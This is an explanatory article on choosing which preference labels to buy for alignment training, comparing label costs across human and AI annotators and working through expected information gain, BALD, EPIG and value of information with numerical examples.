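# Information gain per dollar as a rule for spending annotation budgets in AI alignment

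## How alignment labels are collected and what they cost

Information gain per dollar is a rule for deciding which training labels to buy. A developer with a fixed budget estimates how much the model would learn from each candidate label, divides that by the label's cost, and buys the labels with the highest ratios first. The rule is relevant to AI alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as people want, because much of that work relies on judgements that developers pay for. The most common is the preference comparison, in which an annotator judges which of two responses to the same prompt is better. The annotator may be a crowd worker, an expert or another AI model.

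### From a prompt to a trained model

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a large body of text, and then to imitate answers that people wrote. Neither stage does much to improve qualities such as tone or harmlessness, for which no single answer is correct. Developers use comparisons for these qualities because picking the better of two answers is easier than writing a good one.

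*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, describes one pair of responses from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on several language models. The prompt asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. One response is just "Jacob Zuma". The other names Cyril Ramaphosa, adds that this was true at the model's last update, and suggests checking a recent source. The annotator prefers the longer response, and that choice is one label. Annotators often grade their preference on a scale (an early interface at the AI company Anthropic had eight points), but training usually uses only which response they preferred. When several people judge the same pair, the developer has to merge their answers, for instance by majority vote. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) treats this step as a separate design decision.

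The comparisons then train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and outputs a score. Developers usually make one from an existing language model by swapping its last layer for one that produces a single number. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. For a prompt x and responses A and B with scores r(x, A) and r(x, B), it assumes

P(annotator prefers A to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

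Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, and a three-point lead raises it to 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Only the differences between scores matter, so adding ten points to every response would not change any prediction.

The last step is reinforcement learning. The language model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable, with a penalty for moving far from the starting model. Reward models have errors, so training without the penalty can raise scores without improving the answers. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Direct preference optimisation (DPO) drops the separate reward model and trains the language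 model directly on the comparisons. It keeps the Bradley-Terry formula, but a response's score becomes a constant times the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the trained model and its probability under a fixed reference model.

### Select, label, retrain

A developer can buy all its comparisons at once, or buy them in rounds so that early labels guide the choice of later ones, which is called active learning. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) used a simple form of active learning for text classification rather than preference comparisons. They trained classifiers to detect hostility towards immigrants in German TikTok comments, starting with 30 labelled comments. In each of ten rounds, they used a selection rule, a formula that scores the remaining comments, to choose 50 more. They added the labels for those 50 to the training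 set and retrained the classifier from scratch, ending with 530 labels. The team had collected all the labels beforehand and revealed each one when the rule selected its comment.

The baseline for any such rule is random selection, which picks the next batch by chance and needs no computation to speak of. The most familiar competitor is uncertainty sampling. For every candidate, the current model gives a probability p that the label will come out one way, and the rule buys the candidates with the highest predictive entropy:

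H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

For preference pairs, p is the Bradley-Terry probability. A pair at 50% has an entropy of 1 bit, compared with 0.47 bits at 90% and 0.08 bits at 99%, so uncertainty sampling means paying for labels on the pairs that the model rates as near ties. The formula doesn't account for why a pair is near 50%, which may be because the model was trained on nothing similar or because annotators disagree about it.

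Hakimi and colleagues tried four selection rules, two of them based on uncertainty, and none reliably beat random selection. A language model had already removed about nine tenths of the comments as irrelevant to immigration, which may have left less room to improve on random selection.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) ran a larger loop, on preference pairs, in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, a project that built a family of open reward models. In each of eight iterations, they trained a reward model, tested it on pairs that people had labelled, and searched a pool of unverified pairs for ones resembling its mistakes. They added eight similar pairs for each pair the model got wrong, and one for each it got right with 90% confidence. Language models then labelled the new pairs, using similar human-labelled pairs as examples. This concentrated labels where the reward model did badly, an approach similar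 to uncertainty sampling except that it starts from known errors.

### What goes into the price of a label

Annotators on the Skywork project spent between 10 seconds and 5 minutes on each pair, at an estimated cost of $0.10 to $0.70 per pair. The range is probably wide partly because the protocol required annotators to search the web for factual claims and have a language model run any code. Fewer than 20 people produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week, and the effort took about nine months. Some of them were co-authors who worked without pay, so an outside buyer might well pay more per pair.

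Annotators with more expertise are paid more. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), whose annotators worked through the vendor Scale AI, lists the project, the skills it needs and regional living costs among the factors that set pay, but its ethics statement gives no amounts. Some datasets deliberately use annotators with different levels of expertise. MultiPref, which *ResponseRank* (2025) describes in detail, has four judgements for each of its 10,461 pairs, two from people with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two from ordinary crowd workers.

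MultiPref shows that one usable label can combine several paid judgements. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), three to five people independently judged each pair and justified their choices in a sentence or two. If even the three closest judgements differed widely, the pair was left out of reward-model training, so the money spent labelling it did not contribute to that training. For the earlier *HelpSteer2* (2024), the vendor collected up to five annotations per sample, kept the three that agreed best, and put every annotation through at least two human reviews.

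Any price per label needs a note of which labels it counts, because discarded work can more than double the price. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) compares people and language models at deciding whether "they" means one person or several. Crowd workers cost a nominal $40.98 per 100 examples, but the researchers had to pay everyone and kept only some workers' answers, which raised the price to $93.33 per 100 usable examples. Local students cost $68.75, more than the crowd's nominal price but less than its price per 100 usable examples. Per 100 correct labels, the crowd was cheaper again, at $59.82 against $85.13 for the students.

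Each comparison also requires two responses. Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook that shares its title with the survey, that comparisons work best on responses from the current family of models, because different models write differently. A developer that retrains between rounds may therefore need new responses as well as new labels. Liu, Zeng and colleagues tried generating new responses for the prompts they had collected, but their budget was too small to do this at scale, so they used pairs that others had already published.

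Selecting which examples to label also costs money, because the developer pays to score every candidate, including those it never has labeled. Suppose a score costs a tenth of a cent and the developer scores 100 candidates for each label it buys. Selection then adds 10 cents per label, which is tolerable for a human comparison that costs a dollar but is 100 times the price of an AI label that costs a tenth of a cent. Late in its project, the Skywork team also came to think that a language model should first describe how the two responses in each pair differ, so that annotators could start with the most useful pairs, but running a model over millions of pairs was too expensive.

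Retraining is cheaper, at least for small models. *Balancing the Budget* (2025) reports fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on 10,000 examples in about an hour, on a processor that rents for $1.75 an hour. That is roughly two hundredths of a cent per example (the paper gives a much lower figure, which does not follow from its inputs). Ten rounds of retraining from scratch on a steadily growing set would raise the cost to about a tenth of a cent per example.

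It is harder to put a dollar figure on the time spent waiting for labels. Lambert describes a typical smaller contract with a data vendor as worth about $500,000 and lasting six weeks, with labels arriving in weekly batches. The buyer can therefore change what to label next perhaps five times. Teams have to book labeling in popular fields such as mathematics and coding weeks ahead, so they cannot simply pause while they retrain the model. If the model has not visibly improved by the fourth or fifth week, the team may have to keep collecting comparisons of responses from a model it no longer trusts.

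### Fixed costs and per-label costs

These items do not all grow with the number of labels. The cost of a labelling project is the sum of

- fixed costs, which the developer pays once: writing instructions, negotiating a contract, recruiting and training annotators;
- costs per round: retraining, scoring the pool, generating new responses, waiting;
- costs per label: the annotator's time, repeat judgements, review, and any fee the platform adds to wages.

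The fixed cost can be substantial. For *HelpSteer* (2023), about 200 annotators received written guidelines with worked examples, took a training course, and were tested on 35 sample responses before annotation began. Under Lambert's typical contract, the first weeks are mostly for calibration, and the buyer can expect to discard a larger share of the early batches than of later ones.

Hakimi and colleagues ran a small project in which they paid £18 for a qualification test, £54 for a pilot, £162 for the main round and £77.92 in platform fees. The total was $416 for 5,000 comments, which gives their headline price of $0.083 per comment. One person labelled some of the comments, three people labelled others, and all six annotators labelled the rest, making 8,150 judgements at about 5 cents each. Because comments in the training pool had only one judgement each, they cost less than the headline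 price, while those in the test set cost more.

When a developer chooses which pair to have labeled next, only the per-label cost differs between candidates, because the money for instructions and training is already spent. Fixed costs affect whether to hire people at all, and per-round costs affect how many rounds to run.

### Current prices

In *Lecture 7* of the course that accompanies his textbook, Lambert estimates that human preference judgements cost from $1 to more than $10 per prompt, and AI ones less than a cent. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) uses an estimate of $1.30 per human sample and checks its results for prices from $1.00 to $1.60.

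| Annotator | Price | What it buys | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI model (GPT-5.2) | $0.001 | one comment, classified | Hakimi and colleagues |
| AI model | under $0.01 | preference feedback on one prompt | Lambert |
| Crowd worker | $0.083 | one comment, classified | Hakimi and colleagues |
| Crowd worker | $0.41 paid, $0.93 usable | one pronoun judgement | *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* |
| Trained annotator with search and AI tools | $0.10–0.70 | one preference pair | Liu, Zeng and colleagues |
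| Human, grade not stated | about $1.30 | one preference sample | *Human or Synthetic?* |
| Human, grade not stated | $1 to over $10 | preference data on one prompt | Lambert |

The rows cover different tasks, and a comment of a dozen words takes less reading than two full chatbot answers. The table has no row for specialists. Lambert does not say that the $10 end of his range is the price for specialists, and a firm public figure for what a specialist's comparison costs is hard to find.

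The cost gap between human and AI labels has widened quickly. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) put a human comparison of two summaries at $0.67 and an AI one at $0.06, a ratio of about eleven. The human figure came from a cloud provider's list price and left out annotator training. In *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges* (2024), 2,000 comparisons by crowd workers cost $720, or $0.36 each, while about 50,000 from a cheap OpenAI model cost $100, or $0.002 each. Lambert's estimates now imply a ratio of at least a hundred. The labels also differ in their errors. Lambert repeats a rule of thumb that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while AI labels are consistent but more biased.

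At prices like these, $1,000 buys around a million labels from an AI model or about 770 human comparisons. There are three competing rules for how to spend it. The first is to buy the most labels, taking the cheapest until the money runs out and counting every label alike. The second is to buy the most uncertain labels, ranking candidates by predictive entropy regardless of cost. The third is to buy the most information per dollar, dividing each candidate's expected information gain by the cost of its label and starting with the highest ratio. Expected information gain is how much the label is expected to reduce uncertainty about some stated quantity.

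## Expected information gain and how it differs from uncertainty

Expected information gain (EIG) takes predictive entropy and subtracts the part that no amount of learning would remove. For a candidate pair x with a label y that nobody has bought yet, and an unknown quantity θ that the label might help to pin down,

EIG(x) = H[y | x] − E_θ( H[y | x, θ] ).

H[y | x] is the predictive entropy, computed from the model's current average prediction. If the developer knew θ, which for now is the set of correct parameters for the reward model, the Bradley-Terry formula would give the exact chance that an annotator prefers A. H[y | x, θ] is the entropy of that chance. Since nobody knows θ, the information gain formula averages this entropy over the values that are plausible given the labels bought so far, weighting each value by how plausible it is. This average is the label noise, and subtracting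 it from the predictive entropy leaves the uncertainty that the label can help to resolve.

The slides for Stanford's course *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* describe the ideal question to ask an annotator as one where the "model is uncertain, but human can give a clear answer". When the annotator chooses between two responses, the expected information gain (EIG) is between 0 and 1 bit.

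### From Lindley to BALD

The measure is older than machine learning as a field. The statistician Dennis Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, adapted Claude Shannon's theory of communication to score experiments. His measure is the entropy of the experimenter's beliefs about θ beforehand, minus their expected entropy once the result is in:

EIG(x) = H[θ] − E_y( H[θ | x, y] ).

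MacKay (1992) applied such measures to choosing training data, in *Information-based objective functions for active data selection*. He proposed three options for what the information should be about, each with its own selection rule.

Lindley's form is hard to use with a large model because a developer would have to update the model on each possible answer to every candidate and measure the uncertainty over all its parameters each time. For 10,000 candidate pairs with two possible answers each, that means 20,000 updates. *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues, 2011) uses the fact that a label gives exactly as much information about θ as θ gives about the label. Swapping the two gives the formula at the top of this section, which needs only one update and the entropies of some two-way choices. Houlsby and colleagues named the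 rule Bayesian active learning by disagreement, or BALD, because it scores a candidate highly when plausible versions of the model make confident predictions that conflict. The same paper showed that learning from comparisons can be treated as classification with a pair as the input, so the rule also applies to preference data.

### Two pairs at 50%

The formula is easy to work through by hand with an ensemble, where each member stands for one plausible value of θ. Suppose the ensemble's average prediction is 50% for each of two response pairs. For the first, the tied pair, every member predicts that annotators will choose A 50% of the time. For the second, the split pair, half the members predict 90% and half predict 10%. In Bradley-Terry scores, every member rates the tied responses as equally good, while on the split pair half the members put A ahead by 2.2 points and half put B ahead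 by the same margin.

Predictive entropy is 1 bit for both pairs. For the tied pair, each member's own prediction also has an entropy of 1 bit, so EIG is 1 − 1 = 0. For the split pair, each member's own prediction has an entropy of 0.47 bits, so EIG is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits.

| Members' predictions that A wins | Average | Predictive entropy | Label noise | EIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all 50% (tied pair) | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
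| half 90%, half 10% (split pair) | 50% | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| half 99%, half 1% | 50% | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| nine tenths 90%, one tenth 10% | 82% | 0.68 | 0.47 | 0.21 |
| all 90% | 90% | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 |

Lindley's form gives the same answer for the split pair. Before the label arrives, each half of the ensemble is equally likely to be right, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. If the annotator chooses A, the odds become nine to one in favour of the members that predicted 90%, because they gave A nine times the probability that the others did. That leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty. If the annotator chooses B, the odds move equally far the other way, so the label removes 0.53 bits in either case. A label on the tied pair leaves the odds unchanged, because every member gave it the same probability.

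After one label, the split pair matches the table's fourth row (or its mirror image), with nine tenths of the weight on one prediction. A second annotator's judgement of the same pair is now worth 0.21 bits, less than half as much as the first. This gain is only an expected one, because a label can also raise uncertainty. If the less likely answer comes back, the two camps return to even odds and uncertainty rises from 0.47 bits to 1. The more likely answer lowers it to about 0.1. Weighted by probability, the two outcomes give an average fall of 0.21 bits.

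Uncertainty sampling can't distinguish the tied pair from the split pair, and it ranks the tied pair above the pair in the fourth row, even though the model would learn something from the fourth-row pair. An extreme case is a pair made of the same response twice. Any Bradley-Terry model predicts exactly 50% for this pair, so its predictive entropy is the highest possible and its EIG is 0.

This matters for preference data because much of the entropy in it is noise. *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (Melo, Tigas and colleagues, 2024) puts the usual rate of agreement between annotators at 60% to 75%. If every pair is equally noisy and the annotators are interchangeable, 75% agreement means that each annotator has about an 85% chance of making the more common choice, which amounts to 0.60 bits of noise per label. At 60% agreement, the noise is 0.85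 bits, which leaves at most 0.15 bits of each label for the model to learn from.

Houlsby and colleagues built an artificial classification task to test this. They put a block of points with noisy labels on the boundary between two classes, where a rule based on predictive entropy would select them. As expected, entropy-based selection did badly there and BALD did well. Selection by committee vote also did badly. Each member votes for the label it considers more likely, and the method selects the points with the most evenly split votes, so it ignores how confident the members are. If half of an ensemble gives A a probability of 51% and the other half gives it 49%, the vote is evenly split, but EIG is only about 0.0003 bits.

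Disagreement is a cruder score than information gain, but it can still work better in practice. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) compared vote-based disagreement with information gain for learning reward functions from recorded behaviour in control tasks, and they favour disagreement among the members of an ensemble (*Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*).

### When the two rules agree

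If every candidate has the same amount of label noise, including none, the two rules rank candidates identically, since subtracting a constant doesn't change the order. Statisticians proposed entropy-based selection for this situation, where a quantity is measured with an instrument that is equally imprecise everywhere. Houlsby and colleagues found that entropy-based selection performed about as well as BALD on several real classification datasets, and they took this as a sign that those datasets had little noise. Preference comparisons are different because, in the Bradley-Terry model, labels are noisier when the two responses are closer in score.

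The rules also choose the same question when only one number is unknown. The Stanford slides use the Rasch model from educational testing, in which the chance p of a correct answer depends on the gap between a person's ability and a question's difficulty. The information an answer gives about ability is proportional to p(1 − p), which is highest at 50%, so the best question is one the person has an even chance of getting right. Every question measures the same ability, and questions differ only in how steeply the chance of a correct answer changes with it.

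The slides sum this up as "Measure where uncertainty is highest", which is misleading for a reward model with many parameters unless one says which uncertainty. In their own formula for that case, the gain from a comparison grows with log(1 + p(1 − p)v), where p is the predicted probability that one response is preferred to the other and v is the variance of the model's estimate of the score gap between them. Half of this logarithm, in base 2, is roughly the EIG in bits. A pair with p = 50% and a precisely estimated gap (v = 0.1) has an EIG of about 0.02 bits. A pair with p = 90% and a poorly estimated gap (v = 4) has an EIG of about 0.22 bits, though its predictive entropy is less than half as high.

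### Information about what?

So far θ has been the reward model's parameters, as in BALD, but the definition doesn't require that. In their review *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design*, Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023) point out that we can define an EIG for almost any quantity, provided we can simulate it together with the label. The choice of quantity matters a great deal, because a label that is informative about one can be useless for another.

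A large model has many parameters that hardly affect the answers anyone will ask it for. *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues, 2023) gives an extreme example. A flexible model is learning an unknown curve, and we care only about the curve's height between 0 and 1. Knowing the height at one point gives almost no information about the height a few units away. Suppose we measure the curve at 100, 200, 300 and so on up to 10,000. At the noise level in the paper's example, each measurement yields about half a bit about the whole curve, so all hundred yield about 50 bits, but they yield practically no information about the stretch from 0 to 1. With more measurements, spaced further apart, the information about the curve grows without limit while the information about that stretch shrinks to zero.

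They found the same failure in a simulated classification task with a pool of 100,000 unlabelled points and a budget of 50 labels. BALD did far worse than random selection, and its results got worse as the pool grew, because a bigger pool contains more unusual points and BALD tends to select points at the edges of the data. A pool of prompts scraped from the web could well have the same problem. Labels for prompts in obscure formats may provide a lot of information about reward model parameters that don't affect how the model scores answers to ordinary users' questions.

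**Predictions.** Bickford Smith and colleagues propose measuring information about the labels of the inputs that the finished model will actually face. They call this expected predictive information gain, or EPIG:

EPIG(x) = E_x*( H[y* | x*] − E_y( H[y* | x*, x, y] ) ).

Here x* is a pair drawn at random from the target distribution, for instance prompts that users send, and y* is the label it would get. EPIG is the expected reduction in the model's uncertainty about y* from seeing y. The idea is old. *Test Distribution-Aware Active Learning* (2021), an earlier paper on EPIG, traces it to MacKay, who averaged over a fixed set of inputs rather than drawing them from a distribution as EPIG does. In statistics, *On the Sample Information About Parameter and Prediction* (Ebrahimi, Soofi and Soyer, 2010) likewise treats Lindley's measure and predictive information as separate quantities.

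The split pair's label gives 0.53 bits of information about the parameters, but how much it gives about a target pair's label depends on the target. It gives 0.32 bits if the same two camps also divide 90% to 10% on the target pair, and none if they make identical predictions on it. *When, Where, How* (2026), which uses the measure with models for tabular data, states more generally that the gain for a target is zero exactly when no possible label would change the prediction for it. A label also can't give more information about a prediction than about the parameters, since it affects predictions only through them.

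In the experiments by Bickford Smith and colleagues, EPIG matched or beat BALD on every dataset. Its lead was widest when the model had to tell handwritten 1s from 7s but the pool contained all ten digits. EPIG kept much of its performance when they drew the targets from the pool, which is useful for developers who don't know exactly what users will ask. These were classification tasks with labels already in the dataset, so the experiments didn't involve people judging responses.

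**Decisions.** A developer ultimately wants to know which policy is best, a policy here being a way of answering prompts, such as one of several candidate language models. The value of information is how much a label is expected to improve that choice:

VOI(x) = E_y( max_a E[u(a) | y] ) − max_a E[u(a)],

where u(a) is the quality of policy a. The first part is the expected quality of the policy the developer would pick after seeing the label, and the second is the expected quality of the one it would pick now. If no answer would change the pick, the label has no value, however many bits it carries.

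Suppose half of an ensemble has learned that annotators care only about accuracy, and the other half that they also care a lot about brevity. The split pair compares a long, accurate answer with a short answer that contains a mistake, so its label provides 0.53 bits of information about which half is right. Now suppose the developer has to choose between model P, which is accurate and brief, and model Q, which is inaccurate and long-winded. Both halves of the ensemble prefer P, so the label would not change the choice, even though it is informative about the parameters and about how annotators would judge other pairs of this kind.

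Now suppose model R, which is a little less accurate than P and much briefer, replaces Q. The accuracy-only members give P an average score of 3 and R a score of 1, while the others give P 1 and R 2. With even odds, the developer expects 2 points from P and 1.5 from R, and picks P. A label that favours accuracy raises P's expected score to 2.8. A label that favours brevity lowers it to 1.2 and raises R's to 1.9, so the developer switches to R. The expected score after the label is 2.35, the average of 2.8 and 1.9, so the label is worth 0.35 points. Its EIG about the parameters is still 0.53 bits, as before.

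Using the value of information directly can be expensive, because the developer would need to work out the best policy after each possible answer to each candidate, and for a language model that could mean a training run every time. Houlsby and colleagues add that people often don't know in advance what the model will be used for, or want it to do well on many tasks. Lindley similarly wrote that his experiments aimed "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world". MacKay describes independence from any later test or decision as a distinctive feature of expected information gain. This independence is a drawback for a developer with one particular decision to make, because bits are then only a proxy for the improvement that the money is meant to buy.

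### What the formula takes for granted

EIG is calculated from the developer's own model, so errors in the model can make it wrong. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) cites a 1979 result by Bernardo that justifies basing decisions on EIG when the data come from the assumed model. When they do not, the rule may favour purchases that look very informative but turn out not to be.

The most basic requirement is that the spread of plausible models roughly matches what is still unknown. If the members of an ensemble all start from the same pretrained language model and have seen no legal prompts, they may all predict about 50% for a pair of legal answers because none has any information about which is better. The formula treats this shared ignorance as label noise and gives the pair an EIG of zero, just as it does for the tied pair. An earlier attempt to use BALD on preferences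 found no benefit over random selection, which Melo and colleagues attribute to poor uncertainty estimates.

They also attribute the problem to buying labels in batches. If a pool contains ten near-copies of the split pair, each scores 0.53 bits, so a simple rule selects them all, even though the others are worth 0.21 bits or less once the first is labeled.

A second requirement is that the right answer is among the hypotheses. MacKay conceded in his abstract that, for all three of his criteria, this assumption "may prove to be their main weakness". *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying* (2025) explains that the updated beliefs become unreliable or biased if no setting of the parameters can reproduce how people choose. Rainforth and colleagues accept that reasoning about data that don't exist yet unavoidably depends on the model to some degree, and say that simple heuristics can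 be better when an accurate model is out of reach. *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (2025) offers a modified information gain that performs about as well as the standard one when the model is right and tends to do better when it is wrong.

*On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) tested this and other assumptions with simulated people, comparing BALD and a second active method with random questions. In one experiment, the simulated person decided by a short series of yes-or-no tests, while the learner's model was a weighted sum of features. When the mismatch was large, the active methods did about as well as random questions.

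The noise model must also be correct. Bradley-Terry assumes that annotators choose less consistently only when two responses are close in quality. Suppose they also misread the question and give the opposite label 20% of the time, however large the gap in quality. The predictions of 90% and 10% on the split pair should then be 74% and 26%, and its true EIG is 0.17 bits rather than the calculated 0.53. A noise model that omits these errors would therefore overstate the value of pairs on which the ensemble's members make confident, conflicting predictions.

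Keswani and colleagues simulated two kinds of inconsistency. In one, choices became more variable when the options were close in value, much as Bradley-Terry assumes, and choosing questions with BALD still led to faster learning than choosing them at random. In the other, the simulated person's underlying preferences varied from one answer to the next, and the active methods had an advantage only when the variation was small.

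Finally, the formula assumes that a person has one fixed preference, but people often work out what they think about moral questions while answering them. In simulations where the person's preferences settled only after a number of questions, BALD recovered well if the cases had few features. When the cases had many features and the person's preferences changed drastically, both active methods did no better than random questions, and sometimes worse, because they had chosen their questions based on earlier answers that no longer reflected the person's preferences.

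### When annotators hold different values

People sometimes disagree about which of two options is better because they want different things, and it is hard to say how much a label on such a pair is worth. The paper by Keswani and colleagues reproduces a comparison from a study of kidney allocation, in which patients A and B would each gain 25 years of life. A works 10 hours a week, supports three elderly dependants and has waited five years. B works 30 hours a week, has no elderly dependants and has waited one year. Suppose half the annotators put dependants and waiting time first and choose A 95% of the time, while the other half put work first and choose B just as often.

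A reward model with one score per response can only learn the average, which is 50%. Once all members of the ensemble have learned it, the case is identical to the tied pair, with 1 bit of noise and an EIG of zero. If the model were given each annotator's group, the remaining entropy would be 0.29 bits, so 0.71 bits of the supposed noise is a predictable difference between people. Liu and colleagues note in their survey for statisticians that human feedback is noisy and also varies between annotators, whereas the Bradley-Terry model assumes a single underlying reward.

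Label noise is the uncertainty that would remain after the model had learned everything it could, and the example shows that what it can learn depends on what the developer has chosen to model. The developer can give each group, or each annotator, its own scores. The disagreement then becomes learnable, and the same pair can have a high EIG as long as a particular group's preference is still uncertain. Alternatively, the developer can make θ the share of people who prefer A, so that labels estimate this share as an opinion poll would. If every share is equally plausible at the outset, the first label is worth 0.28 bits.

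Without a change of this kind, the rule will probably handle contested pairs badly. Early on, ensemble members may disagree because each has fit different annotators' labels, so the rule allocates money to labeling the pair. As labels accumulate, the members converge on the average and the rule stops funding labels for the pair, leaving a model that represents neither group. The simulation with shifting preferences is a reasonable proxy for this, because a model that can't tell annotators apart can't distinguish a crowd with different values from one person who keeps changing their mind.

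Modelling the groups does not settle whose preference the trained model should follow. If 70% of annotators are in the group that favours A, the pooled chance of choosing A is 68%, and A gets a score 0.75 points higher than B. Reinforcement learning then makes answers like A more probable for every user, including those who agree with the other 30%. More labels would make the 68% estimate more precise but would not change the outcome for those users.

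## Why information per dollar and labels per dollar favour different purchases

The two rules favour different purchases because a label's cost is only weakly related to how much a model can learn from it. This argument has several parts, any of which can fail.

Labels differ in how much information they give. A label on the split pair from the last section gives 0.53 bits, and one on the tied pair gives none. The care that annotators take also matters. In the Skywork project, Liu and colleagues had the same annotators label three similar sets of pairs. When the annotators saw only the conversation and the two responses, their labels raised the reward model's average benchmark score by 0.4 points. The gain was 1.1 points when they also had a language model's notes on what a good answer to each prompt should contain, and 3.2 points when they had search engines and AI assistants as well. Differences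 between the sets could account for up to 0.6 points, so the 0.4-point gain may be noise, but the 3.2-point gain isn't.

Labels also differ in price, and the most expensive one in the first section costs about 10,000 times as much as the cheapest. More expensive labels don't necessarily provide more information. A crowd worker paid by the hour costs at least as much for the tied pair as for the split pair, and probably more, because near ties take longer to judge. The price of a label has no upper limit, but the answer to a yes/no question carries at most 1 bit.

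Information per dollar and labels per dollar both favour the cheapest label if every label carries the same information, or more generally whenever the cheapest label provides the most information per dollar. If every label costs the same, as it may for a developer who pays one vendor a flat fee per pair, labels per dollar gives no reason to prefer one pair to another, while information per dollar ranks pairs by expected information gain (EIG).

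*Labels or Preferences?* (Dong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) formalises the argument for a buyer who can pay for a true label or for a cheaper judgement of which of two AI-generated labels is closer to the truth. Whether the judgements are worth buying depends on their information gain relative to their cost, and the best purchase can be a mixture of the two. The buyer always needs some true labels, because without them the estimate may not approach the right value, however many judgements the buyer adds. The team used the method to estimate how hedging relates to politeness in online requests, and didn't train a language model with it.

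### Bits per dollar

Take a yes/no question to which both answers are equally likely, and an annotator who gives the correct one with probability a. The label carries

1 − H(a) bits,

where H is the entropy formula from the first section. This is the EIG with θ as the correct answer: the predictive entropy is 1 bit and the label noise is H(a). In communication theory the same expression is the capacity of a noisy channel, and Lahouti and Hassibi (2016), in *Fundamental Limits of Budget-Fidelity Trade-off in Label Crowdsourcing*, modelled crowd workers as channels of this kind.

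| Annotator | Price | Accuracy | Bits per label | Labels per dollar | Bits per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | $1.00 | 95% | 0.71 | 1 | 0.71 |
| Cheap annotator | $0.10 | 70% | 0.12 | 10 | 1.19 |
| Cheap annotator, less accurate | $0.10 | 60% | 0.03 | 10 | 0.29 |
| AI model, barely better than chance | $0.001 | 52% | 0.001 | 1,000 | 1.15 |

Labels per dollar favours the ten-cent label over the expert's whether the ten-cent annotator is 70% or 60% accurate. Information per dollar favours the ten-cent label at 70% but the expert's at 60%, and the two are equal at about 66%. Information falls this quickly because it shrinks roughly with the square of the annotator's edge over chance. Halving the edge from 20 points to 10 leaves about a quarter of the information, so the 60% annotator would have to charge about 4 cents to match the expert.

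The table gives the value of each label as if it were the first on its question and as if errors on different questions were independent. These assumptions are a reason to doubt the last row, where a model that is right 52% of the time and costs a tenth of a cent per label beats the expert on information per dollar. A developer who relied on the table alone would hardly ever hire an expert.

### What repeated labels add

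Even when annotators err independently, the information in their labels on the same question overlaps. The first label from a 70% annotator provides 0.12 bits and the second adds 0.10. Ten labels provide 0.68 bits on one question, compared with 1.19 bits if spread across ten questions. For a dollar spent on a single question, the expert therefore provides slightly more information, at 0.71 bits.

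Lahouti and Hassibi derived the minimum cost of reaching a given accuracy with any scheme of questions. Their limit implies that reaching 95% accuracy with annotators who are 70% accurate takes at least 0.71 / 0.12, or about six labels per item, which cost $0.60. Getting near that minimum would require queries carefully designed to cover several items each. A plain majority vote needs 15 labels per item, or $1.50, so a developer who only wants reliable answers to particular questions should pay the expert.

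Their calculation assumes independent errors, on the grounds that different people know different things. Suppose instead that the same fluent but wrong answers fool most of the cheap annotators. Each annotator is right 90% of the time on three quarters of the questions and wrong 90% of the time on the rest. Their overall accuracy is still 70%, and the first label still provides 0.12 bits. The second label adds only 0.03 bits, and ten labels together provide 0.19. A million labels would also provide 0.19 bits, because they can only establish what these annotators tend to believe, which is wrong on a quarter of the questions.

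Survey statisticians have a formula for this kind of redundancy. If the errors of any two annotators have a correlation of ρ, then k labels on an item are worth

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones, and no number of labels can be worth more than 1/ρ. In the example ρ is 0.57, so the ceiling is 1.75 labels.

AI models make correlated errors of this size. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers answer questions about what follows from a short text, and compared their answers with the majority answer of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39 in the main dataset, so the nine were worth 2.2 independent votes, and adding more models with the same correlation could not raise that above 2.6. The first five models were worth 90% as much as all nine. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, whereas nine independent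 annotators of the same accuracy would almost never all be wrong together. On preference pairs, the nine were worth 2.0 votes. Kohli roughly estimates that ten human labels are worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, treating people as interchangeable.

More accurate models can make more similar mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 preference pairs. The three averaged 92% accuracy, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they gave only 1.4 effective votes. On the same pairs, five small open models, each with two prompts, gave 3.75. The small models still weren't a better purchase, because they were right only 63% of the time. The number of effective votes measures redundancy, so a developer also has to multiply it by the information in each vote. By the formula above, that is 0.05 bits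 for a 63% label and 0.60 bits for a 92% label. The majority vote of the three large models was right on 93% of the pairs and that of the small ones on 60%, partly because ties counted as errors.

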